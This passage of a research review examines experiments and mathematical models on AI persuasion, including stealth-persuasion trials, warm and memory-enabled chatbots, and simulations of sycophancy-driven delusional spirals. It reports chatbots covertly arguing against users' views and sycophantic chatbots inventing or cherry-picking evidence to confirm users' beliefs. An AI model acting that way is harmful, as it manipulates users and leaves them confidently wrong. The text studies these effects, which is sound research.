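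Group averages could also hide a few individuals who beat the AI, but a simple ranking would show some debaters far ahead by luck alone. Each debater had about 18 conversations, so under the same assumptions an individual average has a standard error of about 4 points, and the luckiest of 56 equally skilled debaters would probably score about 9 points above the group's average. The team used random-effects models to estimate how much persuaders within each group really differed. The estimate for debaters was zero, so the team cautiously substituted 0.7 points, the figure for all groups together. It reports that no individual persuader in the first two experiments exceeded the AI. The spread in skill is uncertain with only 18 conversations per debater, but a debater would need to be exceptional to make up 6 points.

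#### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the team tested whether the AI had won because its replies were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost at once. Debaters first got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Participants then talked to a coached debater, the usual AI, or an AI whose replies were limited to human length and speed.

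Models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the team adjusted the requested length every day. If half the planned conversations had averaged 61 words per message and the goal was 51, the team would next request 41 to bring the final average down to the goal. The team drew the delays at random from a distribution around the debaters' average.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasion compared with the usual AI |
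|---|---|---|---|
| Usual AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters, first experiment | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

The AI did 4.2 points worse with the limits, which erased its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. People were randomly assigned to the limited version, so the limits caused the drop. The "tie" is only approximate, because with these group sizes either side could be ahead by about a point.

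The limited AI wrote less and replied more slowly, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered. Participants may have lost interest while they waited. Separate arms for length and speed would show how much each contributes.

The team thinks persuasion depends on the number of factual claims, but most of its evidence is correlational. The usual AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* similarly found that prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive. Once the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, AI was no longer clearly more persuasive than people. But the team did not randomise the number of claims. Groups that made more claims also wrote more words,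 and adjusting for something that happened during the conversation creates the bias described above. A persuader may also make more claims because the listener is interested and keeps asking questions.

Participants' ratings fit the team's explanation but don't prove it. The limits lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each, and ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7. But people who were less persuaded might have rated the arguments as weaker for that reason alone.

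In the conspiracy research, halving the length of replies did not detectably reduce their effect, perhaps because the shorter replies still contained nearly 18 claims per conversation.

#### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations. Its 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or to a control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves.

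Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is well established. The paper's headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is much less precise, because it divides by the canvassers' small and uncertain effect.

The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9 pence larger with the AI, but this comparison isn't randomised. The AI persuaded more people to give, so its donors may differ from the canvassers' donors. Participants also rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about possible reasons for giving. These ratings don't explain how it raised more, because they could simply reflect that participants found it convincing.

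The team contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policies, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The human effect was no longer detectable, but the interval doesn't rule out an effect of up to 1.9 points. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4). When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, a difference that could easily be chance (−2.2 to 5.0).

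#### How far the comparison reaches

The attitude results cover ten British policies. The analysis treated these as a fixed list, so its intervals don't allow for how much AI's lead might differ on other issues. Participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do for a campaign. People may also trust a friend or their doctor more than they would any chatbot.

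The text format probably favoured the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material or type while waiting for a reply. The canvassers' experience came mostly from talking to people, where an AI's typing speed gives it no advantage and a person's voice and presence may matter more. Earlier studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, but they didn't compare a skilled canvasser on a doorstep with a chatbot.

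## Experiments that run for weeks

An experiment with one conversation measures how people react to an unfamiliar chatbot on one day. Someone who uses an assistant every week may come to trust it, stop checking its answers or get bored with it. The assistant may also have stored what they said last month. Researchers have to follow people for longer to observe any of this.

Researchers also need longer trials to find out whether influence adds up over repeated conversations. The effect of a single conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot that argued for immigration moved attitudes by 0.363 scale points, and 0.206 points (57%) remained five weeks later. Neither result shows how much ten conversations would change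 attitudes.

Suppose the tram chatbot moves people by 7 points, and half of any effect disappears within a week. If people talk to it weekly and every conversation works as well as the first, the effect just after each conversation is 7 points, then 10.5, then 12.25, and it levels off at

7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 points.

If people have heard all the arguments by the second week, each further conversation may only restore the part of the effect that has faded, so the effect would never exceed 7. A single-session experiment can't show whether this happens.

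### Assigning a chatbot, a feature or a task

A longer trial can randomise which chatbot people use, whether it has a feature such as memory, or how they are asked to use it. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared people who had to use an AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day with people who used AI as usual. Each week for five weeks, both groups answered questions such as how attached they felt to the AI.

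A compulsory daily task guarantees that people are exposed to the treatment, but some of them would otherwise never have talked to a chatbot about their feelings. In a field experiment, researchers instead change the assistant and let people use it for their own purposes, which makes exposure realistic but possibly rare.

In both designs, the software should log when people talked to the chatbot, for how long and about what. Researchers measure the outcome before the trial, several times during it and again after access ends. Without the measurements during the trial, they can't distinguish an effect that grew steadily from one that peaked in the first week.

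### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

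The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes/no question about the policy. If the standard deviation were 28 points on a 0–100 scale, as in the experiments with expert persuaders, they would be about 1 and 10 points. The overt conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in earlier survey experiments, so the stealth effect probably wasn't small because the participants were unusually hard to persuade.

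The unmodified chatbot is an important control because the stealth chatbot argued against each participant's view, so regression to the mean alone would look like persuasion.

It is harder to tell how small the stealth effect is. If the three groups were equal in size and people's answers correlated at 0.6 over the eight weeks, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.03 to 0.10. The true effect could then be zero or three times the estimate, but still far below 0.36.

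#### The effect among people who were exposed

If 0.034 is the intention-to-treat effect, it covers everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy and so never heard an argument about it. Assuming that the stealth chatbot had no effect on those people, the average is

intention-to-treat effect = share exposed × effect among the exposed + share not exposed × 0.

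Dividing by the share exposed gives

effect among the exposed = intention-to-treat effect / share exposed.

If 20% of the stealth group discussed the policy with the chatbot, the effect among them would be 0.034 / 0.20 = 0.17 standard deviations. The table shows how this effect changes with the share. The 20% and the shares in the table are all invented for illustration.

| Share exposed (invented) | Implied effect among the exposed, in standard deviations |
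|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 9.4% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

The stealth chatbot was unpersuasive if everyone discussed the policy, but if about one person in eleven did, it was as persuasive as the overt conversation and the policy just rarely came up. Interpreting the result therefore depends as much on how often people discussed the policy as on the size of the effect.

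The division is valid only if the stealth chatbot did not affect people who never raised the policy, for example by slanting its answers on related subjects, and if nobody in the control group received the stealth treatment. The calculation also treats exposure as all or nothing, although one person may have read a single sentence about the policy and another may have argued about it for an hour. The result applies only to people who bring up economic policy with a chatbot, who probably follow politics more closely than others.

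Dividing by 20% also makes the interval five times as wide. Under the assumptions above, the estimate would be 0.17 plus or minus about 0.34, which is too wide to be of much use.

A more precise method is to compare people who raised the policy in the stealth group with those who raised it in the control group. Until someone first mentions the policy, the two chatbots should behave identically, so group assignment can't affect who mentions it and the two sets of people are comparable. If 20% of people are exposed, this would reduce the margin from 0.34 to about 0.15, because the answers of people who were never exposed would no longer add noise. The same program has to detect the topic in both groups, and only the first mention is safe to use, because how often people return to the subject may depend on how the chatbot answered.

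#### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into overtly persuasive conversations. The experiment is good evidence for part of this conclusion. It suggests that if a company secretly slanted its assistant on one economic policy, few people would change their minds within two months, far fewer than a survey experiment would suggest.

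Comparing the two treatments doesn't show that hidden persuasion is weaker than open persuasion, because they differed in more than openness. The overt conversation was devoted to the policy, while the stealth chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise. The time between hearing the arguments and the final measurement probably differed too.

Timing alone probably can't explain the gap. If the overt effect faded as in the two earlier studies, 36% to 57% of it would remain after about a month. That is 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations, still four to six times the stealth effect. Openness probably narrowed the gap, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people were less persuaded when they knew a chatbot's aim and instructions. Dose is therefore the most likely explanation, though a chatbot that hides its aim may also have to argue less forcefully.

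An experiment could separate these influences by having everyone discuss the policy with a chatbot, randomising whether the chatbot reveals its aim, and measuring all groups after the same delay. Some participants could have one long conversation and others several short ones. Versions in which the chatbot doesn't reveal its aim would raise the consent problems discussed earlier.

The conclusion also depends on the chatbot waiting for users to raise the topic. A chatbot that brought up the policy first would expose more people, though they might also notice more. People probably ask more about a policy just before a referendum on it. An assistant that slanted its answers on fifty issues might also change someone's general outlook even if it barely affected their view on any one of them, which an experiment on a single policy can't test.

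### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people become attached to chatbots that act like friends. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from very cold and formal to very warm and personal. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Its effect is much harder for a participant to undo through conversation than that of a prompt. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

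At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. A single-session study would therefore have overstated the lasting gap, reporting one nearly three times as large. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any point. The study compared versions made warmer and colder than the default model, so it doesn't measure how much warmth adds to an ordinary assistant.

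People who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and said they relied on the chatbot somewhat more (by 2.7 points). Reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The sadness grew over the month in every group, but mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of the growth may come from the study ending.

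After four weeks, users of the warm versions were also 4.9 points more inclined than users of the cold ones to believe that AI is actually conscious, and 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. But warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over that period.

A second trial, with 1,506 people, tested a single conversation followed by a month without any. The warm versions had no clear effect on belief in AI consciousness (0.9 points, p = 0.40) or on interest in companionship (1.3 points, p = 0.51). Kirk and colleagues conclude that beliefs about consciousness change only with repeated interactions. They may be right, but people in the first trial answered just after their twentieth conversation, while those in the second answered a month after their only one, by which time any effect might have faded. People also weren't randomly assigned between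 the two trials. A better test would randomise the number of conversations and measure everyone the same length of time after their last one.

The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but about a quarter would show it if ratings drifted at random, so that figure alone means little. The randomised comparison between warm and cold versions of the chatbot is more informative. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people (one-sided p = 0.025), which is suggestive but needs replication.

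### What memory adds

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, a feature that can't be tested in a single session. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied it over five days in *Tailored to you*. Each day, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking with a chatbot about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. They were randomly assigned to a chatbot that kept no information, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long survey about their life and personality.

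Personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, to about the same degree. In a test of over-reliance, people with personalised chatbots didn't accept significantly more impossible suggestions than the others. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had few effects, even though people clearly noticed it.

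The results on advice show how the first day can mislead. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the plain one, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory version and 0.41 for the survey version. By the fifth session, the gap for the survey version had roughly halved. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them. The memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, but the researchers note that its prompt already contained instructions for personalising answers, which may explain the difference. To isolate memory, they could have given all groups the same instructions and changed only the information supplied.

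Akbulut and colleagues attribute the daily rise in closeness, competence and usefulness to repeated exposure. But everyone in the analysis had all five conversations, and the topic changed every day. The rise could also come from later topics suiting the chatbot better, or from people answering the same questions five times. The same problem affects the finding that people in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. A group that answered the daily questions without talking to a chatbot would help separate these explanations.

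Memory can also change what an assistant tells people. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this in the preliminary analysis *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). In November 2026, 167 Americans put the same political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Repeating each question showed how much answers varied by chance. Memory changed the political slant of answers by slightly more than that (0.16 standard deviations). The answers may have leaned towards the user's party, but that effect was only 0.08 standard deviations and could be chance (p = 0.07). The audit didn't measure users' opinions, so it can't show whether the difference influenced anyone.

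### What goes wrong in long trials

#### Other chatbots

Researchers can control which assistant people use during a ten-minute study but not over eight weeks. A participant in Kalla's stealth group could ask another chatbot about the same policy and get a balanced answer. Members of a control group may also use a chatbot much like the one being tested. If the treatment has an effect of 6 points and half the control group gets the same effect from a similar chatbot, the measured difference is only 3 points.

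Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their use of other chatbots outside the study and found that their results held when they adjusted for it. This adjustment is safe only if the treatment didn't change outside use. If people disliked their assigned chatbot and went to ChatGPT for advice instead, that switch is part of the treatment's effect, and the adjustment would remove it. It is better to measure outside use in every group, report it and keep the unadjusted comparison as the main result.

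#### People who stop using the chatbot

In a long trial, people can stop using the chatbot without leaving the study. Someone who gets bored after a week can still answer the final survey, and their answer belongs in the intention-to-treat analysis. Researchers should therefore pay for surveys separately from chatbot use.

Akbulut and colleagues instead excluded anyone who missed a day. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five. The dropout rate didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.22), but the results cover only people willing to talk to a chatbot about relationships five days in a row. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) also analysed only people who completed all seven days of its longer study. People whom the chatbot annoyed or made lonelier may have dropped out.

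#### Unequal use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, which differed in whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether people had personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. People who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and to socialise less with other people.

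However, nobody randomised how long people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The main analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone who became lonelier in the second week for other reasons might have turned to the chatbot more. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers could randomly assign daily time limits or send reminders to a random half of the participants.

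The main comparison of the chatbots also adjusted for daily use. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, this adjustment hides some of the harm.

Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. This is a real possibility, since loneliness also fell in the control group of the seven-day study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, although on four of the seven days it was lower after talking to the chatbot than in the control group. Fang and colleagues' trial can compare voices and topics, but it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

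#### Products that change during the trial

A company may update its model during an eight-week trial. Running all groups at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but the result is then an average over two versions of the model. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running an open model themselves. Researchers who use a commercial product can ask it the same test questions every day to at least detect when its answers change.

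An AI assistant's answers can change during an experiment that runs for weeks. In Princeton CITP's audit before the November 2026 midterm elections, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about whom to vote for cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information. When Princeton CITP repeated the audit about a week after the election, none did. ChatGPT also named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers after the election, compared with 2 of 576 before it. OpenAI may have changed the product, or the answers may have changed because the questions now asked whom people should have voted for. Researchers comparing participants' views before and after the election could have mistaken the effects of this change for the effects of using ChatGPT for longer.

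## Simulating belief change with mathematical models

No trial has lasted long enough to show what happens when assistants learn from users who have themselves learned from assistants, so researchers study this with mathematical models. They also use models to study the delusional conversations that ethics rules keep out of experiments. Researchers call a model with many simulated users an agent-based model.

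Building one involves the following steps.

1. Define the belief. It might be a probability, such as a 50% chance that the tram line will lose money, or an estimate with a margin of error.
2. Write the assistant's reply rule, which sets how its answers depend on the facts and on what the user has said.
3. Write the update rule, which sets how a reply changes the user's belief.
4. Decide who listens to whom. The network may be one user and one assistant, or thousands of users who also talk to each other.
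5. Define the outcome before running anything, for example "99% sure of something false within 100 rounds".
6. Run the simulation many times, because chance affects each run. With 10,000 runs, a rate of 10% has a margin of about 0.6 percentage points.
7. Vary one parameter and keep the rest fixed, so that any change in the outcome comes from that parameter.
8. Replace the assumptions themselves, such as the update rule, and see whether the result survives.

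The small margin of error in step 6 can mislead because it reflects only random variation between runs of the model. Running the model more times won't correct a wrong assumption about how people think.

### A simplified calculation by hand

Suppose a user thinks the claim that the tram will lose money has a 50% chance of being true. A chatbot passes on one piece of evidence at a time, and each piece favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. This model is simpler than the published ones because the chatbot doesn't react to the user.

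Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, each favourable message multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The user starts at odds of 1 to 1, so ten favourable messages raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 to 1, a probability of 0.983.

A second user knows that 80% of the chatbot's messages are favourable regardless of the facts and the other 20% reflect real evidence. The probability of a favourable message is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 if it is false. Each favourable message multiplies the odds by only 0.92/0.88 ≈ 1.045, and after ten of them the user's belief is 0.609.

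Both users apply the same rule to the same ten messages and differ only in what they assume about the chatbot. The second user also gives an unfavourable message its full weight, because this chatbot never fakes one. A single unfavourable message would cancel about nine favourable ones.

### A model of delusional spirals

Chandra and colleagues added the assistant's missing reaction to the user. Their simulated user considers two statements, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance of being true. Each round of conversation then works as follows.

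- The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
- The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 0.6.
- With probability π, the sycophancy parameter, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent evidence to do so. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
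- The user updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false statement at any point.

The first simulations used a naive user, who takes every reply for an honest report of randomly chosen evidence. Each reply multiplies or divides this user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and a spiral occurs once replies supporting the falsehood outnumber those supporting the truth by twelve. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). They happened significantly more often at every higher value tested, even 0.1, and in half of all conversations when π was 1. The reply rule doesn't favour the falsehood, and the same chatbot made other users equally sure of the truth, depending on which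 opinions they happened to voice early on.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, because invented evidence could mislead people even without sycophancy. This chatbot caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above 0. The sycophantic chatbot caused more because it replied to a user's doubt in a way that strengthened the doubt, which made the user more likely to voice it again.

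#### Telling only the truth

The researchers then barred the chatbot from inventing evidence, but it could still choose which of its two true pieces of evidence to report. At least one of them supports the falsehood in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds, so a user who voices the false opinion will usually get true evidence that supports it.

The table gives the share of naive users who spiral, calculated from the model's rules with no limit on the number of rounds. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers most of the figures somewhat.

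| Sycophancy parameter π | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Truthfulness helps a lot in this model, but a chatbot that picks true facts to please users can still mislead many more people than an impartial one.

#### Users who know about sycophancy

An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often (π). The user starts with every value of π equally likely, then estimates both π and the truth of the statement during the conversation. Spirals were much rarer among informed users. When the chatbot could invent evidence, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the user detected the sycophancy and stopped believing the replies. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the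 one that could invent evidence, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when the chatbot only selects among true facts.

A general theorem about Bayesian updating limits how often the informed user can spiral. Someone who starts at 50% and has a correct model of the source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood. The informed user's model is correct, so their rate of spiraling can't exceed about 1% on average across the values of π they consider equally likely. The high rates in the table all belong to the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The paper's title is accurate in saying that spirals occur "even in ideal Bayesians", but most of the danger in the model comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small increase in the rate of spirals matters when a billion people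 use chatbots.

### Assistants that learn from their users

The chatbot in that model never learns, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models an assistant that learns from its users. Many users, who don't talk to each other, and one assistant try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes a new, noisy measurement each round. The assistant combines its own estimate with those of all the users, and each user then combines the assistant's estimate with their own measurements.

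The weight a listener gives to another's estimate depends on how certain the other is and how much the listener trusts that certainty. A trust of 1 means the listener takes the stated certainty at face value, while a trust of 0.1 means the listener counts it at a tenth. The assistant's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the assistant is λ₂.

The trouble comes from double counting. Users treat the assistant as an independent source, although its estimate already contains theirs. When a user's view comes back from the assistant, it looks like confirmation, so the user becomes more certain and passes this certainty on in the next round. With N − 1 users, one trip to the assistant and back multiplies the shared certainty by

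(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements correct any early errors. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues proved that estimates then settle on a false value. They also ran fifteen simulations in each of three setups.

| Setup | Product | Result |
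|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Estimates converged on the true value |
| B | 1.0 | Estimates still moved towards the true value, but with too much confidence |
| C | 1.1 | Every run settled on a false value |

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to pass the threshold. The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the number of users. If trust stayed the same, lock-in would look almost inevitable for an assistant with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. If the assistant gave each of its users a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require users to give the assistant's estimate more weight than its stated certainty justifies.

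"False" also has a weak meaning here. Under the theorem, the final estimate won't equal the true value, but it could still be close. If 100 users measure something with a typical error of 10 points, their first average is already within about a point of the truth, and the group might lock in there. The group would then have unjustified confidence in a nearly correct answer. The result would be more worrying if the early errors were all in the same direction, but the model rules this out by making them independent.

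The researchers also looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They reasoned that if assistants feed users' ideas back to them, the variety of ideas in users' messages should turn downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, which covered moral, political and religious ideas, variety did turn downwards at all three updates they could study. But over the whole period, it fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. In analyses that followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, and two of these results were statistically significant.

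Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. If a new version is better at some tasks, people may use it for different things, which would also change the variety of their messages. Less variety also doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

### Networks and tipping points

Real users also talk to each other. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a standard network model in which each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages the views of the people they listen to. The paper adds an assistant that trains on everyone's current views and feeds a summary back. Beliefs always converge in this model, so the outcome of interest is how far the consensus ends up from the plain average of everyone's initial information, which is the best available estimate.

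An assistant can bring the consensus closer to that average by giving weight to people who have too little influence in the network. But the right weights depend on who listens to whom, which no developer knows exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the assistant updates slowly enough, some weights improve the consensus across a wide range of networks. If it updates too quickly, essentially none do, because it keeps training on views it has just shaped. Separate assistants trained on local or specialised information avoid this problem, and replacing them with a single global one makes the consensus worse on at least one topic.

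In the lock-in model, the remedy would be for users to discount what they hear, whereas here it is to retrain the AI less often or on narrower data. But nobody in this network receives new evidence after the start, so the model can't show whether later facts would correct a skewed consensus.

Tipping-point models instead ask when a gradual change in sycophancy causes a sudden change in belief. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a single user's belief by H, the logarithm of the odds that a delusional view is true. In the simplest version, H changes at the rate

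aH − 2r × sinh(H).

The first term is the feedback, and a is the assistant's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards doubt with a strength set by r. (The function sinh grows faster and faster as H moves away from zero, so extreme beliefs meet the most resistance.)

When a is below 2r, the user's confidence always returns to 50%. Above 2r, 50% becomes unstable and the user settles on one side or the other. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. At a = 1.1 the user ends up 68% sure of one view, and at a = 2 about 90% sure. If the model is right, preventing a spiral takes much less outside evidence than ending one, because a little is enough to move an undecided user towards the truth, while a user who has already settled on the delusion needs strong and sustained evidence to change their mind.

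*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), by the same researchers, puts many such users into a network where friends pull each other's beliefs together and a few well-connected people move steadily towards the truth. In simulations with 1,000 people, these few could draw the whole network out of a shared delusion. With a fixed budget, the best strategy was to have very few of these people move towards the truth very quickly. But the researchers define the budget as influence multiplied by speed, which lets speed rise without limit as the number of people shrinks, so the advice partly follows from the definition. Their formula also fails in tightly clustered networks, which many groups of friends resemble. The researchers also describe a model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when users are satisfied, which speeds up spirals.

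### Sensitivity analysis

These models show what would follow from their assumptions, but not how often those outcomes occur among real users. Researchers can use sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time, to find which assumptions they most need to get right.

Chandra and colleagues report that a different starting belief or a stricter definition of a spiral changes the overall rates but not the pattern. However, they gave the chatbot only two pieces of evidence per round, for convenience. If it had five to choose from, at least one would support the falsehood in 92% of rounds. Under the same rules, a truthful chatbot with π = 1 would then mislead about 40% of naive users instead of 15%, close to the 50% for one that makes things up. Most real controversies offer far more than two facts, so requiring an assistant to be truthful may help less than the original simulation suggests.

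The sycophancy parameter, π, matters just as much. Chandra and colleagues put it at roughly 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that models in that benchmark behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. With a chatbot that can invent evidence, about 35% of naive users would eventually spiral if π is 0.58, and about 6% if it is 0.15. Even the lower rate is not a forecast, because neither benchmark figure measures exactly what π represents, and real users are neither fully naive nor fully informed.

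### Calibration to human data

Calibrating a model means choosing parameter values that make it reproduce real observations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a model to 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, and how quickly that influence faded.

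| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

"Turns" refers to the turns of whichever side is being influenced. The average depends on how often delusional messages occurred, as well as on the strength and half-life of the influence. The average is in log-odds, so 1.09 means that the odds of a delusional message were typically about three times as high as they would otherwise have been.

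A model without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the messages much worse (p < 0.001). On average, the largest influence was the chatbot's on itself. The spiral model by Chandra and colleagues leaves this influence out, because its chatbot responds only to what the user has just said. A chatbot that also sticks to its own earlier claims might keep a delusion going even after the user begins to doubt it.

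The fit doesn't prove that the chatbots influenced anyone, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. If a user starts a conversation about having discovered a secret physics, both sides may produce delusional messages for as long as the topic lasts, and the mathematical model would count this as influence. The labels may add to the problem, because the language model that assigned them was also given the three preceding messages. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. When the language model labelled a user message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed only 67% of the time. The 19 people had also donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so the estimates don't describe ordinary users.

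### Predictions that could fail

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data, so predicting something new is a better test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tests a model closely related to the spiral model. In the related model, the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's current theory. The paper proves that these examples bring Bayesian users no closer to the truth on average but make each user more confident in the theory they started with.

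The researchers tested this on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". After each guess, a chatbot showed them another set that followed the rule, and different groups got different kinds of sets.

| Sets shown by the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
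|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

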